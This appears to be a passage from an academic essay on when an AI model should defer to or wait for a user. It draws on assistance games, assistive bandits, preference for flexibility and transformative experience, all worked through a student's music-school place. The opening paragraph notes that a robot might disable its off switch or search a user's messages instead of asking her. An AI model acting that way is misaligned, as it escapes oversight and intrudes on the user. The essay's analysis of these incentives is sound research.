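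"The Off-Switch Game" also names a limit of its model that matters more for Mira. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If there were other sources, the robot might have an incentive to disable its off switch, consult them, and then decide for itself. The uncertainty of Mira's assistant gives it a reason to find out what she wants, but it could do so by going through her old messages and search history instead of asking her.

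## The view that the user's own uncertainty is the source

An assistant could read and understand everything Mira has written and still not know whether a musical life would suit her, because Mira doesn't know either. On the second view, only this remaining uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to keep her place open for months.

### An assistant that knows everything the user knows

One way to test this view is to imagine an assistant that knows exactly what Mira now knows about herself, including how confident she is in each of her hunches. Suppose this assistant would still do better to hold the place until spring. It knows every preference that Mira knows she has, so its reason can't be uncertainty about those. As long as there is a fact about whether music suits her, the reason must be that she hasn't found it out.

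If Mira has wanted to be a musician since she was nine, the imagined assistant takes up the place today. But if she is unsure and puts the chance that music suits her at one in four, the assistant can only adopt her estimate. Giving up the place is then worth 4, and holding it until she knows is worth 4.75, just as if Mira were deciding alone.

In the hotel booking, by contrast, Rob gained 8 by waiting for Alice's answer, although she knew all along what she wanted. If Rob had known everything that Alice knew, it would have gained nothing by waiting. A defender of the second view can argue that the 8 was not the value of waiting for new information. The human and the machine in an assistance game receive the same reward, so it is natural to treat them as one decision-maker. This pair learns nothing when Alice answers, because she only passes on what she already knew, whereas a planner who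 postpones building on wild land is waiting for information that nobody has.

But the formulas don't require the decision-maker to be the pair. From Rob's position, the 8 fits the definition of quasi-option value, and so does the 1.75 in the case where Mira knows what she wants but can't be reached on a research ship. The second view is more plausible as a claim about what is left to wait for when the user and the assistant can talk freely.

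In standard assistance games, the human knows her reward from the start, so the assistant has no reason to wait for her to discover it. This is still the usual assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes a game in which the human's preference can change from round to round. But nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins, and the human knows her preference in each round when she acts, so she never has to discover it.

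### Dividing the value of information

The test suggests a way to divide the value of information. Let K stand for what the user could say today if the assistant asked her everything, and θ for the whole truth about her. Three quantities matter:

V(none) = maxₐ E[ U(a, θ) ]

V(told) = E[ maxₐ E[ U(a, θ) | K ] ]

V(all) = E[ maxₐ U(a, θ) ]

The first is the value of acting on the assistant's guess, the second of acting on what the user can say, and the third of acting on the truth. Then

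V(all) − V(none) = [ V(told) − V(none) ] + [ V(all) − V(told) ]

The first bracket is the value of what she can say now, and the second is the value of what she will learn later. The identity holds simply because V(told) cancels. Neither bracket is negative, by Good's theorem. This split and the sums below are arithmetic applied to the examples of Alice and Mira, not results from the literature.

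In Neth's version of the hotel example, Alice knows exactly what the booking is worth to her. The table shows what happens if she knows less. In every case, Rob believes that any value between −40 and 60 is equally likely.

| What Alice knows about the booking | Value of asking her and obeying | Gain from asking | Gain left for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact value to her | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Whether its value is above or below 10 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
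| Whether its value is above or below 30 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Only what Rob knows | 10 | 0 | 8 |

In the last row, Alice averages over the same range of values as Rob and also gets 10, so she approves. Rob would have booked the hotel anyway, so deferring gains nothing. The theorem that deferring is strictly better for an uncertain machine doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the human knows what the action is worth to her.

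In the second row, Alice approves if the value is above 10, because it then averages 35, and refuses if it is below 10, because it then averages −15. Asking is worth 0.5 × 35 = 17.5. She makes a mistake only when the value is between 0 and 10, where she turns down a hotel she would have liked a little. This happens one time in ten, and she loses 5 on average when it does, which accounts for the missing 0.5.

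A user's uncertainty about herself gives a reason to wait only if resolving it could change her choice. If Alice knows whether she would like the hotel but not how much, asking her is still worth the full 18.

If Mira already knows whether music suits her, the assistant can gain the full 1.5 by asking her today. If she knows no more than the assistant, asking gains nothing, and waiting until spring gains only 0.75.

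A user who can't settle the matter may still be able to say whether waiting is worthwhile. Suppose Mira has a hunch, and as far as the assistant knows, she is equally likely to put her chances at 0.1 or 0.4. With either answer, taking up the place today is no better than giving it up, since even at 0.4 taking it up is worth only 4. But holding the place is worth 3.7 at 0.1, so she should let it go, and 5.8 at 0.4, so she should hold it. An assistant that asks first, and waits only if her hunch is favorable, can expect 4.9, compared with 4.75 for one that waits without asking.

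### Helping someone who is still learning

A model of a user who is still finding out what she likes has to let her learn from experience, as the model in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) does. The paper gives the example of a robot that helps someone organize her desk while she is trying out different layouts. If the robot assumes that she likes whatever layout she has used most, it may settle on one she was only testing.

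The multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. A player faces N machines, or arms. Arm k pays a random reward with average μₖ, and she knows none of the averages. In the assistive version each round has three steps. First, the human suggests an arm, based on earlier pulls and their rewards. Then the robot pulls that arm or another one. Finally, the human sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot sees her suggestions but never the rewards. Its aim is to minimize regret, the reward she misses because it doesn't always pull the best arm:

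regret after T rounds = Σₜ ( μ* − μ(aₜ) )

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, and μ(aₜ) is that of the arm the robot pulls in round t.

Someone who already knows the best arm is easy to help, even if she sometimes suggests another by mistake. Suppose that she suggests each arm with a fixed probability and the best arm with the highest. The robot can simply pull the arm she has suggested most often. Proposition 1 says that the total expected regret then stays finite however long the game lasts:

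E[ regret ] ≤ Σᵢ ( μ* − μᵢ ) / ( √f* − √fᵢ )²

The sum runs over the inferior arms, and f* and fᵢ are the probabilities that she suggests the best arm and arm i. A player who has to learn by pulling arms can't do as well, because for some rewards her regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Helping a learner is at least as hard as learning alone, because the robot can't know more about the rewards than the pulls have revealed to her.

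Copying her most frequent suggestion also works for some learners. Chan and colleagues call a human and robot consistent if their average regret per round tends to zero. They show that copying is consistent if she suggests the truly best arm most often (Proposition 3). But a learner may never do so, and copying can fail forever if she is greedy, meaning that she always suggests the arm with the best record so far (Proposition 4).

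Suppose an assistant books Mira's Friday evenings. The cinema reliably gives her 0.5. An evening with an amateur orchestra gives her 1 seven times in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.7, but she doesn't know this. She tries the orchestra first, and there is a 30% chance that the evening goes badly. If it does, she asks for the cinema the next week. She has now asked for each once, and the assistant breaks the tie in favor of her latest request. She learns nothing about the orchestra at the cinema, so its record stays at zero and she keeps asking for the cinema. Each request makes the assistant more confident that she prefers films, and she loses an average of 0.2 a week for as long as the arrangement lasts. The proof of Proposition 4 works the same way. There is a positive probability that the human and the robot both choose the familiar arm in the same round, and once they do, they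 choose it forever.

Proposition 2 offers a remedy that works if the human suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other. The robot pulls every arm from time to time, less and less often but without ever stopping, and in all other rounds it pulls the arm she has suggested most often. Mira's assistant, for example, would sometimes book the orchestra when she had asked for the cinema. These forced trials eventually correct her records, and because they become so rare, the average loss they cause per round tends to zero.

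Proposition 5 is more surprising. Some people follow a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, staying with an arm when it gives a reward and switching at random when it doesn't. Alone, such a player does badly, because she leaves the best arm whenever it fails to give a reward. But each of her suggestions reveals whether the last pull gave a reward, so the robot can work out every reward and play as well as the best possible learner could. Chan and colleagues conclude that a better learner isn't always easier to help, since the robot needs a human whose choices reveal the rewards she has seen.

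They tested these results on simulated humans who chose among four arms for 50 rounds. Each arm paid either 1 or 0, with an unknown probability. They trained a neural network to act as the robot for each type of human, and compared it with a robot trained to help someone who knew the best arm and chose at random one time in ten. The table shows how much each robot added to the human's total reward.

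| How the simulated human learned | Robot trained on that way of learning | Robot trained on a human who knew the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best record so far, or at random one time in ten | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (chose each arm with the probability that it was best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favored arms that might turn out well) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
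| Gittins index (close to optimal play) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The correctly trained robot helped every learner except the last, who had little to gain and did slightly worse because the training was only approximate. The robot that assumed the learner knew the best arm left four of the five types worse off than playing alone. It was also overconfident, and for three of the five types, its estimate of the rewards was worse after watching five choices than before watching any.

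In another version of the game, the robot moved first in each round and either pulled an arm or let the human choose. It began by pulling all the arms about equally often so that she could learn their rewards, then watched what she chose, and finally pulled the arm she seemed to like best. A robot trained on a human who already knew the best arm skipped the first of these steps. So when a user is still learning, her early choices may be poor evidence of what will suit her, and an assistant can do better by helping her learn before it asks. The evidence comes entirely from simulations, and Chan and colleagues list the lack of realistic human behavior and an unchanging environment as limitations.

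Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who tries to infer a learner's rewards only by watching her. If they assume only that her average regret tends to zero, the observer can eventually do as well as she does by guessing that her latest choice is the best one. But it can't work out how much she values the alternatives, because whatever method it uses, there is some learner of this kind for whom its errors never shrink to zero. The observer can do better if the learner chooses each option with a probability that rises with its estimated reward, because the frequencies of her choices then indicate how far apart the rewards are. Mira's assistant would need this extra information, because knowing that she prefers music isn't enough to tell it whether to hold the place. That depends on how the 10, the 4 and the 3 compare.

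Exploring has value in the assistive bandit, but there is no quasi-option value, because passing over an arm never removes it from later rounds. Suppose instead that ten Fridays remain and that Mira would learn from one evening with the orchestra whether she will enjoy it every week, which is worth 1 each time, or never, which is worth 0. She puts the chance that she will enjoy it at 0.4. If she tries it once and then picks the better option each week, she can expect 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7. If she could learn nothing, she would go to the cinema every time, for 10 × 0.5 = 5.

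Suppose the assistant can cancel her membership for a refund, and the orchestra never readmits anyone. The quasi-option value of keeping the membership is 6.7 − 5 = 1.7, so the assistant should cancel only if the refund is worth more than 1.7.

### A preference for flexibility

Long before anyone modeled AI assistants, economists asked what a person's wish to keep her options open reveals about her. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered someone who ranks menus, sets of options from which she will later choose one. She never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it. She may also strictly prefer a combined menu to each of its parts, which would make no sense if she already knew what she would choose. Kreps showed that, given a further consistency condition, she ranks menus as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. Her ranking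 fits a formula of the form

V(A) = Σₛ maxₓ u(x, s)

where A is a menu, x is an item on it, s is one of the tastes she might turn out to have, and u(x, s) measures how good x would be for her with that taste, multiplied by the weight she gives to it.

Mira's spring menu has two items, taking up the place and giving it up. A menu with only the first is worth 2.5 to her, one with only the second is worth 3, and the full menu is worth 4.75. The full menu is therefore worth 1.75 more than the better single-item menu, and this difference is the quasi-option value of holding the place.

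These rankings can't show how likely Mira thinks each taste is. Suppose another person considers the two tastes equally likely. If music suits her, taking up the place is worth 5 and giving it up is worth 1.5. If it doesn't, those choices are worth 0 and 4.5. She assigns the three menus the same values as Mira does. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that existing models had this problem and solves it by letting the ranking of menus depend on outside events that carry information. If a rejection from an orchestra made Mira less keen to keep both options, her reaction would help separate her beliefs from her tastes.

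The formula is also the same whether Mira is learning her tastes or her tastes are changing. The possible tastes s may be hypotheses about what she is already like, one of which she will confirm by spring, or tastes that she will acquire. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* models a person whose preferences undergo passing shocks. In its basic version each shock is independent of the last, so a change in taste teaches her nothing about a lasting preference, yet she still wants flexibility. If Mira insists on keeping the place, then, the assistant can infer that she expects something to affect her choice in spring, but not that she is unsure of preferences she already has, as the second view requires.

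### Options that the user cannot compare

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the off-switch game a user who can sometimes say only that she can't choose between two options. She first sends the robot a list of her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses the list to estimate her utility function. It then has a new proposal, which it can carry out, drop in favor of the status quo, or leave for her to decide.

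In one version, the user has a limit of discernibility, σ. If the utilities of the proposal and the status quo differ by no more than σ, she can't tell which is better and chooses both. The payoff of deferring is then a set containing both utilities. Benavoli and colleagues subtract a penalty ε from each for her imprecision, where 0 < ε ≤ σ.

A pair of payoffs isn't always better or worse than a single payoff, so Benavoli and colleagues use two criteria. Under the strict criterion, the robot should defer if even the lower of the two expected payoffs is at least as good as its best alternative. Under the lenient one, the higher payoff is enough. If the robot knows the user's utility exactly, and the options are too close for her to tell apart, it never does best by deferring. With such a user, the robot's uncertainty about her utility is necessary for it to defer, but not sufficient.

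In the hotel example, suppose Alice knows what the booking is worth to her only if the value is above 20 or below −20. She approves four times in ten, and the booking is then worth 40 on average. Another four times in ten she can't tell, and booking and not booking are then both worth 0 on average, minus the penalty ε. Asking is therefore worth 16 − 0.4ε on either criterion. If the penalty is negligible, Rob gains 6 by asking, out of a possible 8. Alice would gain the other 2 if she learned to tell when a hotel is slightly better than none. If the penalty is greater than 15, Rob should book without asking her.

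Alice's limit never changes in this model, so Rob has nothing to wait for. If a few nights in similar hotels could sharpen her judgment, the missing 2 would become a reason to wait. Waiting might not help with another kind of incomparability that Benavoli and colleagues study, in which a person has several utility functions at once. Mira might know exactly how much a musical life would give her and how much it would take from her family, and still have no way to weigh one against the other. Benavoli and colleagues expect a robot to defer more often to someone like this, because several utility functions are harder to estimate than one. The robot would defer because it doesn't know what she wants, not because it is waiting for her to find out.

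### An assistant that knows the user better than she does

The second view assumes that the assistant has to wait for Mira to find out whatever she doesn't know, but the assistant may already know some of it. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which develops the signalling game further, the user accepts help because she can't find better options by herself. The assistant can remedy this kind of ignorance by describing the options. A stronger objection is that the assistant might also predict Mira's tastes better than she can, perhaps from records of thousands of students who started out with similar habits and doubts.

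Such a prediction would divide the value of what Mira has yet to learn into a part the assistant can tell her today and a part neither of them can know yet. Only the second part is a reason to wait. Suppose the assistant predicts whether music will suit her and is right 90% of the time, both when it will and when it won't. The prediction will be favorable 30% of the time, and the probability that music will suit her then rises from 25% to 75%. If the prediction is unfavorable, the probability falls to about 4%.

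| What the assistant does | Average for Mira |
|---|---|
| Gives up the place now, with no prediction | 4 |
| Holds the place until she knows, with no prediction | 4.75 |
| Acts today on the prediction | 5.05 |
| Gives up the place if the prediction is unfavorable, and otherwise holds it until she knows | 5.275 |
| Acts today on a perfect prediction | 5.5 |

With no prediction, the assistant gains 0.75 by waiting. With a fairly good one, it gains only 5.275 − 5.05 = 0.225, and it should wait only if the prediction is favorable. With a perfect prediction, it would have no reason to wait, however unsure Mira felt. So her uncertainty about herself isn't enough to create quasi-option value if the assistant already knows the answer, and the assistant's uncertainty isn't enough if Mira knows the answer and the assistant can ask her. When the two can share what they know, quasi-option value depends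 on what neither of them knows.

An assistant's evidence determines how much of the value of waiting it can remove. Chan and colleagues point out that an assistant that sees only Mira's choices can't have more information about her rewards than she has. It may still draw better conclusions from that information, for example by recognizing that one bad evening with the orchestra proves very little. To go further, it needs evidence that Mira lacks, such as records of other people, which are useful only to the extent that she resembles those people.

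The accuracy of the predictions may also be hard to check. In this example, the assistant wrongly predicts one time in forty that music won't suit Mira. She then gives up her place at the school, and because she never attends, she and the assistant may never discover the mistake.

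## The view that unformed values are not information

If Mira's values have yet to form, even a perfect predictor could only forecast a change in her. On the third view, this undermines the argument for waiting. Mira may choose differently in spring because she has different values by then, but that wouldn't make her later choice better informed than one she made now.

### Where Good's proof needs fixed utilities

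In Good's theorem, evidence changes only an agent's probabilities. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* assumes that the agent's utility function stays fixed through learning and sets aside experiences that would change it. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rebuilds the proof in another form of decision theory and also has to assume that the agent's basic desires don't change.

Suppose that Mira learns nothing by spring but her values change. Let u be her present utility function, v the one she will have in spring, and aᵥ the act she will then choose because it is best according to v. By her present values, leaving the choice until spring is worth the average of u(aᵥ) over all the values she might acquire. No act can be better according to u than the act that maximizes u, so

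E[ u(aᵥ) ] ≤ maxₐ u(a)

Good's inequality implies that someone who only learns can expect to choose at least as well later, judged by the standard she has now. If her values change without her learning anything, the inequality reverses, and she can expect to choose no better by that standard, and perhaps worse.

Most people do some of both, and a small change in values needn't cancel the gain from learning. Suppose Mira will find out by spring whether music suits her, but there is a 10% chance that she will also come to despise performers and give up the place whatever she has found out. By her present values, this lowers the expected value of holding the place by 0.1 × 0.25 × 7 = 0.175, from 4.75 to 4.575, which is still better than giving it up for 4.

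New knowledge can also spoil an outcome without changing anyone's values. In an example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she likes suspense. If she reads a summary of the novel's plot first, she will prefer the biography. She still likes suspense just as much, but the novel can no longer give her any.

### One place and two standards

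Now suppose that the only change by spring will be that Mira's values form. She has a mild interest in music now, and by her present values a musical life is worth 2.5. That figure is no longer an average over two things that might be true of her. There is a one in four chance that over the winter music will come to matter so much to her that she will value a musical life at 10 and take up the place. Otherwise she will value it at 0 and give the place up. By either standard, giving up the place is worth 4 if she does it now and 3 if she does it in spring.

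| Choice | By her present values | By her later values |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the place now | 4 | 4 |
| Hold it, but give it up in spring whatever happens | 3 | 3 |
| Hold it, and choose in spring by the values she then has | 2.875 | 4.75 |
| Take it up now | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The disagreement is in the third row. By her later values, holding the place is worth 4.75, the same as when she was going to discover whether music suited her. By her present values, it is worth 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.875, because there is a one-in-four chance that she will take up a life she now rates below the alternative. Holding the place would be worth 3 if her values were certain not to change, so the possible change lowers its value by 0.125. Quasi-option value can never be negative, so this difference isn't quasi-option value.

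An expected change in values can even be a reason to close options. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to send a tenth of his payments to effective charities after he retires. He can't withdraw once he has joined. Fernando wants the charities to have the money, but he expects that in retirement he will prefer to give it to his children. Given his present values, the offer is attractive because it is irreversible. Similarly, if Mira is going to hold the place, her present values favor telling the assistant to release it in spring regardless of what she says then.

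She might instead give both standards some weight. If her later values get a weight of w and her present values get the rest, holding the place beats giving it up when

(1 − w) × 2.875 + w × 4.75 > 4

which requires w to be more than 0.6. With equal weights, holding the place is worth about 3.81, and she should give it up.

The required weight falls as the change becomes more likely. It would be one third if Mira had an even chance of coming to love music, and one fifth if she were certain to. Then she would have nothing left to learn about her future, but she would still have to decide how much her future values should count.

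The calculation also assumes that the 10 and the 4 are on the same scale. They belong to Mira at different times, and a person who cares intensely about one thing may feel everything more intensely. If her future enthusiasm should count as 5 instead of 10, holding the place would be worth 3.5 even by her later values, and no weight would justify it. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether anyone can compare utilities between different selves.

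### Planners who don't know what later generations will want

Conservation raises the same problem on a larger scale, because the people who later live without a forest may not share the values of those who cut it down. *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) adds this uncertainty to a standard model of an irreplaceable resource.

A society starts with a fixed stock S and consumes it at a rate c, so the stock shrinks by whatever people consume. Consumption brings utility u(c), and each further unit adds less than the one before. At some random date T, preferences change once and for all. With probability q, the utility of consumption rises to (1 + α)u(c), and with probability 1 − q it falls to (1 − β)u(c). The average multiplier is

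Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β)

Let W(S) be the most utility that a society with the original preferences could get from a stock S, discounting the future at rate δ. A stock left over at date T is then worth ΓW(S) on average, and the planner maximizes

E[ ∫₀ᵀ u(c(t)) e^(−δt) dt + e^(−δT) Γ W(S(T)) ]

where E averages over the possible dates. Proposition 1 says that if Γ is 1, so that the possible rise and the possible fall balance, the planner should consume exactly as if preferences would never change. The proof is short. With Γ equal to 1, the second term is just what the society would have gained after T under its original preferences, so the two problems are identical.

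Suppose someone has 100 irreplaceable bottles of wine to drink over two years, and her enjoyment in each year is the square root of the number she drinks. If she is equally likely to enjoy wine 50% more or 50% less next year, she should drink 50 bottles this year, the same as if her taste were fixed. If she is instead equally likely to enjoy it 50% more or the same amount, she should drink only about 39. Beltratti and colleagues conclude that a planner has a reason to conserve more of a resource only if future generations will care more about it on average, not merely because they may.

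The result depends on a special feature of the model, that the change affects only the strength of a taste, so it doesn't show that uncertainty about future values never creates quasi-option value. The change multiplies the enjoyment of every later unit of consumption by the same factor, so the best pace for using up what remains is the same after a rise as after a fall. News of the change arrives but can't alter a later choice, so one of the three conditions for quasi-option value fails. Even when Γ is above 1, the reason for extra conservation is the expected rise. Beltratti and colleagues show that if the date of the change is known, the planner's problem is formally equivalent to one in which the average change is certain.

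They also suggest that the same equations could describe a discovery, such as finding that part of the environment has unexpected medical uses. Such a discovery would be information by anyone's definition, and Proposition 1 would still hold, so we can't use the proposition to distinguish values that are formed from values that are discovered.

In Beltratti and colleagues' second model, people also value the stock for its own sake, as they might value a standing forest. Utility is u(c) + v(S), and only v changes at date T. If preferences were certain not to change, the society would stop consuming when v′(S) = δu′(0), where consuming one more unit would bring no more utility than leaving it standing forever. The society would want a larger stock if v rose and a smaller one if v fell. News about preferences now matters to the later choice, since the society can resume consumption if v falls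 but can't restore what it has already consumed if v rises. Beltratti and colleagues prove that a planner waiting for the change leaves some stock standing. This stock may be larger or smaller than the one the society would keep if preferences were certain not to change, and it is smaller if a rise is unlikely. They conjecture that this second kind of uncertainty favors conservation, but they couldn't prove it.

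A simpler case shows why it might. Suppose felling a forest is worth 5 at any time, and the standing forest is worth 5 to people today. Their successors are equally likely to value it at 8 or at 2. If today's planner leaves it standing, the successors will keep it in the first case and fell it in the second, for an average of (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5. That is 1.5 more than felling it now, even though their valuation is as likely to fall as to rise. By today's values, waiting gains nothing, because the forest is worth 5 whether it is kept or felled. The planner in Beltratti and colleagues' model wants to respect the preferences of later generations, so the model gives later values full weight from the start. The 4.75 Mira gets from holding her place depends on the same assumption.

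### Choices that change the person who makes them

A planner might owe it to later generations to adopt their values, since they are other people with claims of their own. That reason doesn't apply to Mira, because she will still be the same person in spring. Several philosophers have asked whether someone can choose rationally when the choice will change her.

The best known of them is L. A. Paul, whose *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) summarizes her book with the example of an offer to become a vampire. All the vampires, including an old friend, recommend it, but they say nobody can understand the life before living it. Their enthusiasm is poor evidence, because the bite may have changed what they want.

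Paul distinguishes two ways such an experience changes someone. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches her what something is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes what she most cares about. An experience that does both is transformative in the full sense. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. Someone can't decide whether to have one by comparing what her life would be like with and without a child, because she can't yet imagine life with one. Friends and experts can tell her what it was like for them, but not what it would be like for her.

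The first kind of change is learning, which is compatible with the third view. The second is the kind that Good's proof excludes. But Paul thinks the first often causes the second, because a person who discovers what an experience is like comes to care about different things. This makes the third view harder to apply. A winter in an orchestra might teach Mira what it is like to play with others for six hours a day, and what she learns might change her. Part of her 10 in spring would then reflect something she had found out and part a change in her standard, and she might not be able to separate them. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, raise the more basic question of whether people facing such decisions have any preferences to base them on.

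The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had described the problem decades earlier in *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s that she developed further in *Big Decisions* (2005). She argued that ordinary decision theory suits medium-sized decisions but has trouble with the smallest, such as picking between identical candies, and the largest, which she called opting. A person who opts knows that her choice will transform her beliefs and desires and that she can't take it back. Afterward, she keeps judging the life she chose against the one she rejected.

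Ullmann-Margalit's argument depends on how deeply opting changes a person. Decision theorists can handle an agent who revises some of her probabilities, because they can calculate her new beliefs from her old ones and the new evidence. But opting may also change how she sorts her experience and what she counts as evidence, so she can't work out beforehand what she will believe and want. She can choose rationally only on the basis of her present beliefs and desires, and she will judge her later actions on a different basis. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that such a choice can't be rational in the sense of optimal, though it may still be reasonable.

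She suggests that one reasonable strategy is to divide the decision into smaller, reversible steps. A couple might live together before marrying, and an academic might teach abroad for a term before accepting a professorship there. For Mira, this would mean joining an orchestra while the assistant holds her place.

But small steps can also commit someone without her noticing. Ullmann-Margalit calls it drifting when someone makes a series of decisions without seeing that together they are a big one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love, where neither the first smile nor the first coffee transforms anyone. Mira might hold the place for a month at a time, make all her friends in the orchestra, and reach spring without ever having decided to become a musician. She would still be legally free to refuse the place, but her present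 values might no longer affect her choice.

### How much later selves should count

Pettigrew accepts that values change and asks which values should guide a decision. He argues that someone should decide using a weighted average of her local values, which are the values she has at particular times. Mira's w is the simplest version of this weighting, with one present self and one later self.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short essay for Cardiff University's Open for Debate blog, Pettigrew explains where the weights come from. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self can decide for the group, but only for a time. It must give some weight to later selves, because they will live with the results, and it may also owe something to past selves that made sacrifices for it. If Mira spent her childhood Saturdays practicing scales, her childhood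 self may have a claim on what happens to the place, even if the adult Mira no longer shares that ambition.

These duties don't settle the exact weights. Pettigrew thinks the present self may be allowed to count for a bit more than the others. If Mira weights her present values slightly above her later ones, she should give up the place, since holding it makes sense only if her later values get a weight of at least 0.6. Someone else with the same prospects might give her future self more weight and reasonably keep the place.

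An assistant can't learn how much weight to give Mira's future values by waiting for them to form. If it asks her in spring, she will already have those values and will favor them. But it can ask her now. She may be able to say how far she is willing to be guided by what she will want, even though she doesn't yet know what that is.

### A deeper utility that never changes

Defenders of quasi-option value have a strong reply. A firm gains by waiting to see next year's widget price even though there is no fact today about what it will be, and Mira's future values could be like that price. Suppose she has a deeper utility function that assigns a value to every combination of a life and the values she might have while living it. That function can stay fixed while her tastes change, and learning which tastes she has acquired then gives her ordinary information.

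The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that people's basic tastes are stable and that apparent changes, such as addiction, have other explanations. Standard models of rational choice in decision theory also allow no genuine preference change, according to Dietrich and List (2011). *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2009) compares three ways of modeling such changes. The first explains them all by new information while fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed. The most general also lets fundamental desires change.

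Let x be the value that Mira's deeper utility assigns to a musical life she has come to love. Holding the place is then worth 0.25x + 0.75 × 3, which exceeds 4 when x is above 7. If x is 10, holding is worth 4.75, the quasi-option value is 1.75, and Good's theorem applies unchanged. The third view therefore has to claim that Mira has no fixed standard to supply x, since the lack of a present fact to discover isn't enough to support it.

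Sometimes she clearly would have one. Pettigrew imagines a friend who offers on Monday to bring him ice cream on Friday. On Mondays he prefers lemon sorbet, and on Fridays he prefers dark chocolate. He should ask for chocolate, because he wants to enjoy his ice cream all week long, and only the flavor he enjoys changes. Pettigrew's brother, who hated broccoli, joked that he didn't want to learn to like it because then he would end up eating it, though by then he would no longer dislike it. If Mira wants only enjoyment from her work, and music may or may not come to provide it, then her case is like the ice cream case. Her 10 and her 3 are amounts of enjoyment, and keeping the place has quasi-option value even though her taste for music hasn't formed yet.

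Other changes don't fit this pattern so well. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can work as a conservation officer or a police officer. She now values conformity only a little more than self-direction, and the conservation job would suit her reasonably well. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but it would also make her value conformity much more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. It is hard to say what she values throughout, unless it is getting whatever she prefers at the time.

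Pettigrew has two objections to treating that as her deeper utility. The first is that it puts too much emphasis on satisfaction in the moment. His character Chinara longs to have written a novel but expects to stop caring about it once she has finished. She would never have a finished novel while she wanted one, yet it wouldn't be irrational for her to write it. The second is that it makes changing one's values too easy. Aneri would have to join the police, and anyone would have to accept any transformation, however radical, that left them slightly better satisfied. If hypnosis could make Mira value a life of sorting buttons at 11, she would have to undergo it. Someone who would accept that doesn't seem to value music, or anything else she now cares about, in the usual sense.

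A more moderate version of the deeper utility could take account of how Mira values her whole life at each time. Pettigrew has no objection to this version, because it is one form of his own proposal, with every self weighted equally. In Mira's case, x would be 2.5 + 7.5w, so x is 7 when w is 0.6. The reply restores the formula for quasi-option value, but Mira still has to decide how much her later values count in order to fill in x.

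Her present values may help her to do so, because people also have preferences about what to prefer. In Pettigrew's example, Giang is serious about everything and would like to care a little more for frivolity, so he has a reason to spend time with a friend who does. If Mira wishes music mattered more to her, she might already put x above 7. But her wish could change along with her taste, and Pettigrew doubts that wishes about our values should always override those values.

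The philosopher Agnes Callard has studied people in this position, and *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) summarizes her account of aspiration as working toward a value that one doesn't yet fully understand. A student may practice because she senses that there is more in the music than she can hear. She isn't collecting evidence about a preference she already has or waiting for her values to change by accident. If Mira is such a student, she has a reason today to keep the place, because giving it up would cut short something she is already doing. She doesn't have to give weight to the wishes of a future stranger to have this reason, though she can't yet say exactly what x should be.

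### A reason that needs no information

Keeping options open can also matter because of who is entitled to close them. Pettigrew observed in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that philosophers had hardly considered what changing values mean for autonomy. One exception was the discussion of children's upbringing.

In a 1980 essay, "The Child's Right to an Open Future," the American philosopher Joel Feinberg described a class of rights that adults hold in trust for children. A small child can't choose a career or a religion, so nobody can interfere with that choice yet. But adults can violate her right in advance by closing important options before she is old enough to choose. One of Feinberg's examples was the schooling of Amish children. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court had allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, leaving them with an education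 that prepared them for little besides life on a farm.

Feinberg's argument doesn't depend on anyone learning anything. He saw that one can't justify an upbringing just by asking what the grown child would want, since the upbringing helps shape what the child comes to want. Suppose the assistant could predict perfectly whether Mira will come to love music. Holding her place would then have no quasi-option value. She would still have a right to decide for herself, because the assistant would still be making an irreversible choice that belonged to her.

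The right also applies differently to Mira and to the assistant. Quasi-option value, where it exists, gives both of them a reason to keep the place. A right to an open future protects her against other people, but as an adult she may close off her own future. By her present values, waiting is worse by 4 − 2.875 = 1.125, and she may reasonably refuse to wait. Under this right, an assistant that can reach her should therefore put the choice to her, even if her values are unformed. The right is a reason to hold the place for months only if she is out of reach or wants more time.

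In a 2003 essay, Claudia Mills criticized Feinberg's ideal, arguing that no childhood can keep every option open because opening some closes others. A child who samples a dozen activities will probably never reach the standard that comes from early devotion to one, and a child raised to choose freely among religions can't experience growing up wholly inside one. A longer list of options isn't always better either, because what matters is how good the options are and what a person can make of them. Even parents who aim at openness have to decide what is worth passing on.

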